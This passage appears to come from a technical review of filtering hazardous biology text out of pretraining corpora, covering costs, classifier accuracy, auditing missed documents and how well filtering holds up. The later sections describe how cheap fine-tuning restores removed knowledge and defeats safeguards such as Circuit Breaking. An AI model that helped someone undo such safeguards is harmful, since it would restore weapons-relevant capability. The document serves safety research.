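The chips differ in speed, so the hours are not directly comparable, but the compute required varies far more than the sizes of the corpora would suggest. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly half as many H100-hours as Wang and colleagues estimate for 27 times as much text, even though the keyword list let O'Brien's classifier skip most of the text. The fastText scan needs no GPUs, but it would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, on the 80 processors that Wang and colleagues assume, and less time with more processors.

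The 6,000-hour scan would add less than 2% to the compute used to train Llama 3 8B, a small model by commercial standards. Training that model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, according to *It's All Training* (2026). At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, that is roughly 360,000 H100-hours. For a model with ten times as many parameters trained on the same text, the scan would add less than 0.2%.

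The developer can also spread the cost of a scan over several models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that labeling a pretraining corpus took about three days on eight H100s, and that the same labels could be used for models of any size. Filtering therefore looks expensive for small models only if the corpus is scanned separately for each one.

### Expert time

O'Brien and colleagues assembled their 198,184 training documents without having experts read each one. Of these, 74,272 came directly from the WMDP collections and related sets. The hazardous papers included the papers the test questions were based on, and the general biology papers were sampled from other topics, excluding any that matched certain keywords. A Llama model rewrote some of the papers as lectures, exams or articles, which added 64,376 documents. The remaining 59,536 were web documents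 that matched the keyword list and that Llama had labeled.

Paying specialists to read even the original papers would have been expensive. Suppose each paper took five minutes and a specialist cost $100 an hour. Reading all 74,272 papers would take about 6,200 hours and cost roughly $620,000, more than the $476,000 compute contract that covered all the project's pretraining runs. Reading only the 15,231 hazardous papers would cost about $127,000. These rates are illustrative, but expert labor would still be a major expense at half the price.

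Labels are much cheaper when they require no special knowledge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labeled TikTok comments for hate speech at about eight cents per comment, and GPT-5.2 did so for about a tenth of a cent. Neither price applies to weapons knowledge, because a crowd worker usually can't tell whether a passage about viral vectors is dangerous, and a scientific paper takes much longer to read than a comment.

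Commercial models may also refuse to label hazardous documents. Idahl and colleagues found that some providers' content filters rejected problematic documents, so people had to label a small number by hand. The problem would probably be worse for a corpus of weapons-relevant text. Chen and colleagues avoided it by using a "helpful-only" version of Claude to write their hazardous examples. Anthropic could do this with its own model, but an outside laboratory might need special access or an open-weight model.

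Someone must also write the policy that the labels follow. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks writing theirs, which ran to about 8,000 words. They tested drafts on documents and revised definitions wherever categories overlapped. A policy on hazardous biology would probably take longer, since specialists have to agree on the point at which information becomes dangerous. Marshall and colleagues needed repeated reviews even for short test prompts, and the text in a corpus is far messier.

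Audits need the same specialists. Checking a sample of flagged documents is fairly quick, and Chen and colleagues did so by hand. Looking for misses is much slower because hazardous text is rare among the documents a filter clears. If one cleared document in 10,000 were hazardous, a specialist who read documents at random and spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours, on average, to find one. Audits can be designed more efficiently than this, but they still require people who can recognize the hazard.

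Skipping the full scan saves very little compute when the model is large, so a training method that tolerates missing labels needs a better justification. It might require fewer expert labels, or still work where no affordable classifier finds enough of the hazardous text.

### Replacement text

A developer may want to replace the text that a filter deletes. If the filter removes a share f of the corpus, the developer must start with D ÷ (1 − f) tokens to end up with D. Removing 8.42% means collecting and scanning about 9% more text, and removing half, the most that Rathi and Radford tried, means starting with twice as much.

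Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool to give it as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, so those models saw some text twice. Scanning extra text takes little compute, but good text may be hard to find. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites estimates that web data grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If that continues, data will become scarcer relative to compute and false positives will do more harm, though how much each one matters depends on what the model could have learned from the discarded text.

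### Test runs and repeats

To find out what a filtered model will know, a developer has to train at least two models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compare them. A classifier's scores don't show this. Testing each further filter or threshold means training another model, though a developer who has stored the scores can change the threshold without scanning the corpus again.

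O'Brien and colleagues used more than five times as many GPU-hours for one training run as for filtering the corpus. They released pretraining checkpoints for an unfiltered model and for models trained with three filters of different strengths. Much smaller models would have needed less compute but learned too little for a useful comparison. The team trained only until the unfiltered model scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

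Other projects report using similar amounts of compute. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), training each version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took six or seven days on 32 H100s, or about 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues put the compute for training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at 1,200 GPU-hours. They reduced this to 110 by taking a nearly finished model and adding the text they were testing to its last stage of training.

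That shortcut works for finding text that improves a model, but it works less well for hazard filters. A nearly finished model that trained on unfiltered text already has the hazardous knowledge, so filtering only the last stage would show little about the filter's effect. A developer could instead start with a model trained on strictly filtered text, add the documents that a looser filter would allow, and see whether the model learns the hazardous subject. This might be a way to compare thresholds with little compute, but it would not show what either filter does over a full training run.

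Published costs often leave out failed attempts. *It's All Training* gives an unusually complete account of a project that generated a training corpus with language models. The project's computing jobs took 16,044 GPU-hours, of which 6,145 produced the final corpus and the rest went to exploratory development. The ratio may be different for filtering a corpus. If it were the same, the whole filtering project would take about 2.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final scan.

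Changing the policy adds to the cost. New documents need only a scan with the existing classifier, but a new definition of hazard may require new labels, a new classifier and another pass through the corpus. Essential AI's stored labels can make some revisions cheaper by letting a researcher write a new subject filter in under 15 minutes. Essential AI also suggests storing a numerical summary of each document, which could let a developer train a new classifier without reading the corpus again. Neither method can recover a distinction that the stored information doesn't capture, such as the one between hazardous and harmless virology.

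Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so filtering only the later part is a poor way to save money. If a developer discovers a gap in the policy after training, relabeling the corpus costs a small fraction of what the original training did, but the developer must pay for pretraining again to get a model trained on the corrected corpus.

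## How accurate are the labels, and how can the misses be counted?

Hazardous documents are rare, so a classifier that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of what it flags in a real corpus. If one in every 1,000 documents in a corpus of one billion is hazardous, a classifier with 98% recall that wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents will flag 980,000 hazardous documents and about 20 million harmless ones.

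| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980,000 | 979,020,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 20,960,000 | 979,040,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The classifier misses 20,000 hazardous documents and flags about 20 million harmless ones. Its precision is 980,000 ÷ 20,960,000, or about 4.7%, so a developer who deleted everything it flagged would be deleting mostly harmless text. In general,

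precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the prevalence (the share of documents that are hazardous), r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags. Researchers often test classifiers on balanced sets, which are half hazardous and half harmless. On such a set π is 0.5, and this same classifier has a precision of 98%. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to the corpus as long as its documents resemble those in the test. Precision doesn't, because whoever built the test set chose π.

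*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, therefore recalculates precision for settings where 1%, 5% or 10% of texts are harmful. To be cautious, it uses the low end of the confidence interval for recall and the high end for the false-positive rate. Using these bounds matters most when a test finds no false positives. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless documents, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%. In the billion-document corpus, that would mean 3 million harmless documents flagged and a precision of about 25%, even though precision in the test was 100%.

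*DEMUN* (2026) reports the same arithmetic in a real search for music notation in a library's scanned pages. The first-stage classifier processed 4 million images and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music. Its false-positive rate was only 2.5%, but its precision was 1.5%. The classifier was still useful because music was 40 times more concentrated among the flagged pages than in the collection, and a slower program could check those pages, whereas a filter that deletes whatever it flags has no second check.

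### What a score means

A classifier's score usually lies between 0 and 1, but developers can't safely read it as a probability. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for their ModernBERT classifier at 0.0105, while Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939. These thresholds don't show which filter was stricter, because the scale of the scores depends on the classifier and its training examples.

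The mix of training examples alone can change the meaning of a score a great deal. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, and gives a new document a score s of 0.95. Even if that score is accurate for a balanced set, the odds have to be adjusted for the corpus:

odds in the corpus = s ÷ (1 − s) × π ÷ (1 − π)

The score corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. With a prevalence of one in 1,000, the adjusted odds are 19 to 999, so the chance that the document is hazardous is about 1.9%.

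Scores are more dependable for ranking documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, a random medical document outscored a random non-medical one about 98% of the time. They tested their classifier on a random sample of their corpus, so its precision reflects the real prevalence of medicine there, roughly 9% by their figures. The table shows three thresholds for this classifier. The last column gives its calculated precision if only one document in 1,000 were medical and the error rates stayed the same.

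| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Precision at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the top-scoring fifth of the corpus | 99% | 45% | 0.8% |
| Maximize F1 | 85% | about 72% | 2.5% |
| Flag the top-scoring 5% of the corpus | 51% | 94% | 13% |

Glarou and Jaggi deleted the highest-scoring fifth of documents, because any hazardous document they missed would stay in the training data. They took their negative examples from only the top 5%, because a harmless document among them would train the model against useful knowledge. The threshold with the best F1 score suited neither purpose.

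Their recall figures are also measured against labels from Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, which labeled the sample by majority vote over five attempts. When the researchers labeled 300 documents by hand, Qwen's labels reached an F1 of 0.89 against theirs. A recall of 99% therefore means that the filter caught 99% of the documents Qwen labeled as medical, and these differ somewhat from the ones a person would label as medical.

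### What the published figures for a biology filter measure

O'Brien and colleagues report 44% precision at 98% recall for the keyword list, the first stage of their filter. Shilov and colleagues mistakenly cite these figures as the performance of the hazardous-biology classifier. The appendix on the filters gives no precision or recall for ModernBERT, which classifies the documents that the list catches.

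The test set held 30,330 documents, and about 36% of them were hazardous. Of the hazardous documents, only 2,444 were original papers, while 7,338 were Llama's rewrites of papers and 1,027 were web documents that Llama had labeled hazardous. The reported rates imply that the keyword list flagged about 80% of the test set, compared with 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, so its 44% precision there is a poor guide to its precision in the corpus. A better guide is the set of roughly 75,000 web documents that Llama labeled for the project, all of which the keyword list had flagged. Llama labeled only 11% of them hazardous. If they are typical, about nine in ten of the documents that the list flags in the corpus are harmless by Llama's labels.

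O'Brien and colleagues measured the 98% recall on a test set whose web documents all came from those the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The published scores are consistent with this, since they can be reproduced only if the list flagged essentially all 7,664 of these documents. Recall was also 98% on the papers and rewrites alone, but the list's terms came from papers in the same collection. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the list misses web pages that explain something hazardous using fewer than two of the listed terms, which are the kind of document it is most likely to miss.

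The second stage can't recover hazardous documents that the list missed, because ModernBERT is only run on the documents that the list caught. It can release some of those, which improves precision. If the list caught 98% of hazardous documents and ModernBERT recognized 90% of those, the whole filter would catch about 88%.

### When the best classifier made the worst filter

Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic shows that a test on artificial documents can be badly misleading. The small fine-tuned model worked as a filter on its own, and about as well when the researchers also flagged documents containing many names from a list of dangerous items. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 in the test, but when the researchers added it as a second step, the filter failed, and the resulting models knew slightly more of the hazardous material than unfiltered ones.

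If the second step has to confirm what the first one flags, it can only shrink the set of deleted documents, and each document it releases by mistake puts hazardous text back into training. That can explain why the filter stopped working, but not why the models scored higher than those trained on unfiltered data. The increase was small, so it may have been chance.

The test documents probably explain why nobody anticipated the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the hazardous and the harmless ones as answers to exam-style questions, so the best-scoring classifier used the same model that had written them. An answer to a question about weapons-relevant biology also tends to stay on that subject throughout, whereas real pretraining documents include textbook chapters, forum threads and papers in which the hazardous detail takes up two sentences of the methods section. Chen and colleagues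 also read samples of flagged documents and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove, but that check measures precision and can't reveal missed documents.

A good test score can predict a good filter when the test text is realistic. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on web pages from the collection they used for pretraining. They then set each classifier to remove 20% of tokens and trained models on the rest. The classifiers with better scores generally made better filters.

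### How to label individual tokens

Labeling every token by hand would take far longer than labeling documents, so Rathi and Radford derived token labels from the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity at each token as a combination of a few features from a list of about 16,000. Many features respond to a recognizable subject, such as health in general or research on a particular drug.

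1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. The researchers discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.
2. Software labeled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, at least four standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough, because the broad health features also respond to words from biochemistry.
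3. The label then spread to any neighboring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and kept spreading until nothing changed. This step captures a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of the last word alone.
4. The researchers pretrained two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left, and joined their internal representations of each token. On top they trained a probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to reproduce the labels.

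They chose a probe partly because the labels were noisy, and a more flexible classifier might have learned the noise too. A small model that learns by filling in hidden words, and so already uses the context on both sides, reached an F1 of 0.834 on the test pages. Switching to this pair of models brought the largest gain, raising F1 to 0.880, and larger versions raised it to 0.894.

The F1 scores of Rathi and Radford's document and token classifiers can't be compared directly, because one is computed over documents and the other over tokens. The reference labels also differ, since Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the documents and the autoencoder labeled the tokens. The document classifier had the higher F1, 0.941, but flagging a document can count as correct even when most of its text is about something else. It flagged 18% of documents, and by the autoencoder's labels only half of the tokens in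 them were medical, so its token-level precision was about 50%.

Errors in the test labels also limit the token score, however good the classifier is. Rathi and Radford put the classifier's error rate at 11% against the autoencoder's labels, which they describe as systematically noisy. When the classifier correctly ignores a harmless token that the autoencoder mislabeled, the test counts this as a mistake.

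A small open model may have no features for a narrow weapons topic, so Rathi and Radford also tried cruder labels. They had Claude label whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse at labeling tokens. They also trained larger classifiers on labels from a 13-million-parameter model. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one that had labeled its data, but the larger document classifier was less accurate than its small counterpart. These results suggest that a developer could start with rough labels and still get a usable token filter, though the evidence so far comes only from medicine.

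*Bergson* (2026) describes a way to label tokens by influence instead of topic. Its developers fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from papers on hazardous biology, and estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Removing tokens chosen by these estimates raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens removed at random. The method clearly finds tokens that matter, but it was tested on text that was already mostly hazardous, where the search is much easier than finding a few influential tokens among billions of ordinary ones.

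### How to put a limit on the misses

Auditors can estimate a filter's precision by reading a sample of what it flagged, but to find misses they have to read what it cleared. The two checks can give very different results. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined the social network's labels for harmful posts. About 84% of the labeled posts that the researchers checked were harmful, but the service had labeled only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample of all posts. A filter can also have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the harmful material. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a ten-word filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

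Elusion is the share of cleared documents that are hazardous. In the billion-document example, it is 20,000 ÷ 979,040,000, or about 20 per million. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) says the measure has mostly been used in law, where lawyers search large collections for relevant documents.

Suppose auditors read n cleared documents chosen at random and find nothing hazardous. If the true elusion were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

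(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The auditors therefore need to read 3 ÷ 0.00002 = 150,000 documents without a hit to show that elusion is below 20 per million. At five minutes each, that is 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one specialist.

A filter that meets the target will often fail this test. If the true elusion is 5 per million, a quarter of the target, a sample of 150,000 still has about a 53% chance of containing at least one miss, and each miss the auditors find raises the upper bound they can put on elusion.

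| Misses found in 150,000 documents | 95% upper bound on elusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per million |
| 1 | 32 per million |
| 2 | 42 per million |
| 3 | 52 per million |
| 5 | 70 per million |

To be fairly sure of proving a limit of 20 per million, a developer needs either a larger sample or a filter that does much better than that limit.

Low elusion also doesn't guarantee high recall. In the example, 20 misses per million cleared documents corresponds to 98% recall because the corpus contains a million hazardous documents. If it contained only 100,000, the same elusion would mean a recall of about 80%. A filter that flagged nothing would have an elusion equal to the prevalence, which may be tiny. Auditors therefore also need to know how many hazardous documents the filter caught, which they can estimate by multiplying the number flagged by the precision in a sample of flagged documents.

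*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) estimates recall from separate samples of flagged and unflagged documents, and warns that the estimate can be seriously biased when prevalence is extreme and samples are small. In the billion-document corpus, true recall is 98%, but auditors who read 1,000 cleared documents cannot arrive at that figure. If they find no misses, they estimate recall at 100%. If they find one, they estimate about 979,000 misses in the corpus, and estimated recall drops to 50%.

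Sampling from the whole corpus without separating flagged and cleared text is costlier still. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed to estimate recall r to within a margin w grows in proportion to

r(1 − r) ÷ (w²π)

Estimating a recall of 98% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires a sample of about 750,000 documents if one document in 1,000 is hazardous. If only one in 10,000 is hazardous, it requires about 7.5 million.

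All of these figures depend on reviewers making no mistakes. If specialists recognize only 80% of the hazardous documents they read, a clean sample of 150,000 supports a limit of 25 per million instead of 20. False alarms can distort the estimate more. A reviewer who wrongly calls one harmless document in 10,000 hazardous would report about 15 misses in that sample, even if the filter had missed nothing. A second specialist can easily check those few documents, but nobody will recheck the hazardous ones that the first reviewer passed. Replacing the reviewers with a language model would save most of the cost, but the model's errors would then bias the estimate, which is why Wei and colleagues insist on human labels.

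### How targeted sampling helps, and where it stops

Many of the hazardous documents that a classifier misses score just below its threshold, so auditors can find more of them by reading high-scoring documents more often. In stratified sampling, auditors group the cleared documents by score, read a random sample from each group, and weight each result by the size of its group. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which documents are hazardous.

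Wei and colleagues tested the method on the comments that their word filter had cleared, of which 4.1% were toxic. The best version saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needed. It involved labeling a small pilot sample from every group, then using the remaining labels on the groups where the results varied most. Marchant and Rubinstein take the idea further by giving each document its own chance of selection and updating these chances as labels come in. To avoid skewing the estimate, a document with a hundredth of the usual chance counts a hundred times as much if selected.

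Suppose auditors of the billion-document corpus split the cleared text into the top-scoring 1%, about 9.8 million documents, and the other 969 million. They read 10,000 documents from the top group and find 15 misses, which suggests about 14,700 in that group. A random sample of 150,000 from all the cleared text would have included only about 1,500 documents from the top group, and probably two or three of its misses. By targeting the top group, the auditors get a far better estimate of its misses with a fifteenth of the reading, and they find more examples they can use to improve the classifier.

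They then read 10,000 documents from the bottom group and find nothing. By the rule above, up to 300 documents per million there could still be hazardous, or about 290,000 in total, roughly 20 times their estimate for the top group. To lower that limit to 20 per million, they would again have to read 150,000 documents. Targeted sampling reduces the reading needed to find misses that the classifier scored just below its cutoff, but it does little to rule out those it confidently scored as harmless, such as a protocol in a rare language or in a table that the software garbled.

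Auditors can partly avoid this blind spot by sorting the cleared text with a tool that works differently from the filter. If the filter looks for topics, for instance, they could rank documents by estimated influence. They can also rewrite known hazardous documents in unfamiliar formats and count how many the filter catches, which doesn't require searching for rare text. This test measures recall only for the formats they try, so the upper limit on misses in other formats still depends on how many ordinary-looking documents auditors read.

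## How well does filtering the whole corpus prevent a capability?

Filtering a whole corpus can leave a model little better than guessing on questions about a hazardous subject, with little measured harm to its other abilities. In three of four studies that varied model size, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The protection is much weaker once other people have the model's weights. With a copy of the deleted text, they can restore the lost performance for less than $100 of computing in the cases where researchers have calculated the cost. Even a perfect filter doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt.

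### How much knowledge a filter removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the strong filter, they deleted every document that the keyword list flagged in either phase, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. For the weak filter, they used the same list in pretraining but kept some of the flagged annealing documents based on the ModernBERT classifier's output, so they removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents.

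The researchers could not use the WMDP biology questions unchanged, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They made two smaller tests instead. The first is a multiple-choice test of 868 questions, which excludes every question that three other language models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone. The second has 1,076 questions in cloze format, which means the model sees one answer at a time and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each, so the model cannot compare the options. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

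| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

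On the cloze test, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, their lead over guessing was at least half the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues, discussing a related result, suggest that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which no biology filter would remove. But seeing the options side by side may also let a model use partial knowledge that the cloze format misses. If so, reporting only the cloze scores would overstate how well the filter works.

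The average over the four general tests went from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strong filter and to 57.9% with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably conclude that they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA suggests that the scores are imprecise, since there is no obvious reason why removing virology text would help a model finish a passage. With one training run per filter, the strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU could be real or noise. Tests this broad would also miss damage to a specialty such as gene therapy.

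Anthropic's experiment gave a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Their post describes this as a 33% reduction:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The calculation counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing, which is a sensible way to measure lost knowledge but easy to misread. Out of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would answer about 337 correctly and the filtered model about 308. Each score has a margin of 0.4 percentage points, and if those margins are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be between about 28% and 39%. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced the above-chance score on multiple choice by 42% and their weak filter by 50%, although the models and questions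 differ.

The Anthropic result is hard to interpret mainly because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Some of that lead may have come from patterns in the answer options, such as their length, in which case the filter removed more than a third of the knowledge the test was meant to measure. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The mathematics results were noisier, falling at some filter thresholds and rising at others. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or prompting would restore, which they left to future work.

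### Removing tokens or whole documents

Both of these teams deleted whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared that with filtering individual tokens, which keeps the rest of each document. They tried to keep models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine. At the 521-million-parameter size, they trained models with each classifier set to remove different shares of all tokens, from 3% to 50%. At any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models did better than the document-filtered ones on text about biology, which the models were meant to learn.

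For the largest models, deleting documents produced a compute slowdown of about 30, while replacing medical tokens with a placeholder produced one of more than 7,000. The second figure is best read as "very large", because it apparently depends on extending the curve below the smallest model trained. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so training compute grew with the square of the parameter count, and the largest model used about (1,816 ÷ 61)², or nearly 900, times the compute of the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 would match the largest filtered model with an ordinary model that used much less compute than the smallest one.

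Loss also tends to favor token filtering. A model that never practices predicting medical words will give them very low probabilities, even if it has learned about medicine in other ways. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem for loss masking, and also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on an Indian medical entrance exam and US medical licensing questions. The researchers also asked common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering made the answers about four times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct, according to the paper's text, though the drop in correctness is given as up to 20 times in a chart caption. One answer began with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect. Answers to ordinary requests stayed about as good as before.

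These filtered models produced fluent nonsense instead of answering "I don't know." That might be tolerable for a question about weapons, but it would be dangerous for a patient whose question happened to fall inside the forget set.

### Why the gap widens with scale

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective at each larger model size, because filtered models improve more slowly on the forget set as compute increases. Suppose that an ordinary model's loss on the forget set is aC^(−α) after training with compute C, and a filtered model's is bC^(−β), with β smaller than α. An ordinary model matches the filtered one using some smaller amount of compute C′, where aC′^(−α) = bC^(−β). Solving for the slowdown gives

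C ÷ C′ = (b ÷ a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The exponent on C is positive whenever β is smaller than α, so the slowdown keeps growing with compute. If β is half of α, using 100 times as much compute makes both the slowdown and C′ 10 times larger. The larger filtered model is therefore more capable in the forbidden subject than the smaller one, even though it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart. A developer who wants to keep models below a fixed level of dangerous capability can't assume that a filter that worked for one model will work for the next.

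Roland and colleagues saw the same widening in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their filtered models trained on general text and virology papers but not on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp. As the models grew, their compute ratio on the missing subjects fell, while their performance on general text and virology held steady. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model's progress on any subject is mostly progress in general language, which it can learn from other text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its further progress depends on text about the subject.

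The trend rests on single training runs at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The labels were also unusually clean, because each subject came from its own collection of papers or code. A high loss on cybersecurity papers does not show that a model is bad at hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from very few examples.

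Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. Deleting documents raised the loss on medical test questions by 1.39 at the smallest size and by 1.27 at the largest, so the effect did not grow with model size. With token filtering, the increase grew from 2.39 to 3.04, though they also removed more text at the largest size.

The widening did appear in a different kind of model. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to fill in hidden ones. Biologists use such models to predict how mutations will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They removed viral proteins from the training data and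 compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement.

From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered models gained 0.071. Both gained about 0.23 on non-viral proteins. Filtering therefore removed nearly two thirds of the benefit of scale on viral proteins and almost none of the benefit on non-viral ones. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins, as the formula predicts when β is above zero.

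The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 across all viral measurements, but by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the influenza family. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the filter had worked on viruses in general, even though it had hardly affected predictions about influenza.

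Narrow filtering worked better here than the earlier evidence on niche scientific topics suggests. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, raised it by 0.161. Removing 42 times as much data therefore raised the loss by only 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters mostly affected the viral families they removed, which suggests that these models can't easily infer one family from the others. Language models may be better at filling such gaps, because the same facts appear in many textbooks and news stories.

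### Good labels do not guarantee durability

Maiwald and colleagues had almost ideal labels, since public databases record which organism each protein comes from. But fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed sequences restored performance within the first 1.4 billion tokens at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100. That would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour, and it used less than 0.5% of the compute used to train the model. The model's ability to predict the effects of mutations recovered sooner, at a cost of about $16 to $23 at the same rates.

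Fine-tuning restored some of the ability even without viral data. When the team fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have let through, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still scored 0.091 higher, so the harmless data only partly made up for what the filter had removed.

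Filtering looked harder to undo in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. They fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of papers that WMDP's creators had collected as hazardous, and report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards was Circuit Breaking, which scrambles the activity inside a finished model when it processes hazardous text. Before any fine-tuning, it worked slightly better than filtering, as measured by multiple-choice questions. But it failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, as a well-meaning user might. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

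Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens is cheap, though. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50, and that undoing this filter would cost less than $100. The estimate is plausible because 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of what each model trained on, and would take about nine GPU-hours at the speed of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

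One argument for filtering is that an attacker trying to teach the model the removed knowledge would find the data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions together cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge could be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the filter's durability depend on how easily an attacker can get the data, which the developer doesn't control. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so for them the obstacle hardly exists. But a filter that removes an unpublished laboratory technique may hold up well, because an attacker must first find someone who knows it.

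Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens of such papers, about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. This does not necessarily mean that filtering worked far worse, because O'Brien and colleagues tracked answers to test questions rather than loss. Glarou and Jaggi had pretrained their models on web pages, so fine-tuning taught the style of medical papers as well as medicine, and the model may have matched the loss before it had relearned much of the subject. Their result shows that the loss recovers quickly, but not that a few dozen articles are enough to make a model competent in medicine.

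Their experiment also suggests that much of token filtering's advantage is easy to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal caused a slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found that it only roughly doubled the fine-tuning needed, to 0.23 million tokens. Rathi and Radford's own fine-tuning tests imply a factor of about nine. In both cases, the initial loss poorly predicted how hard the model would be to retrain.

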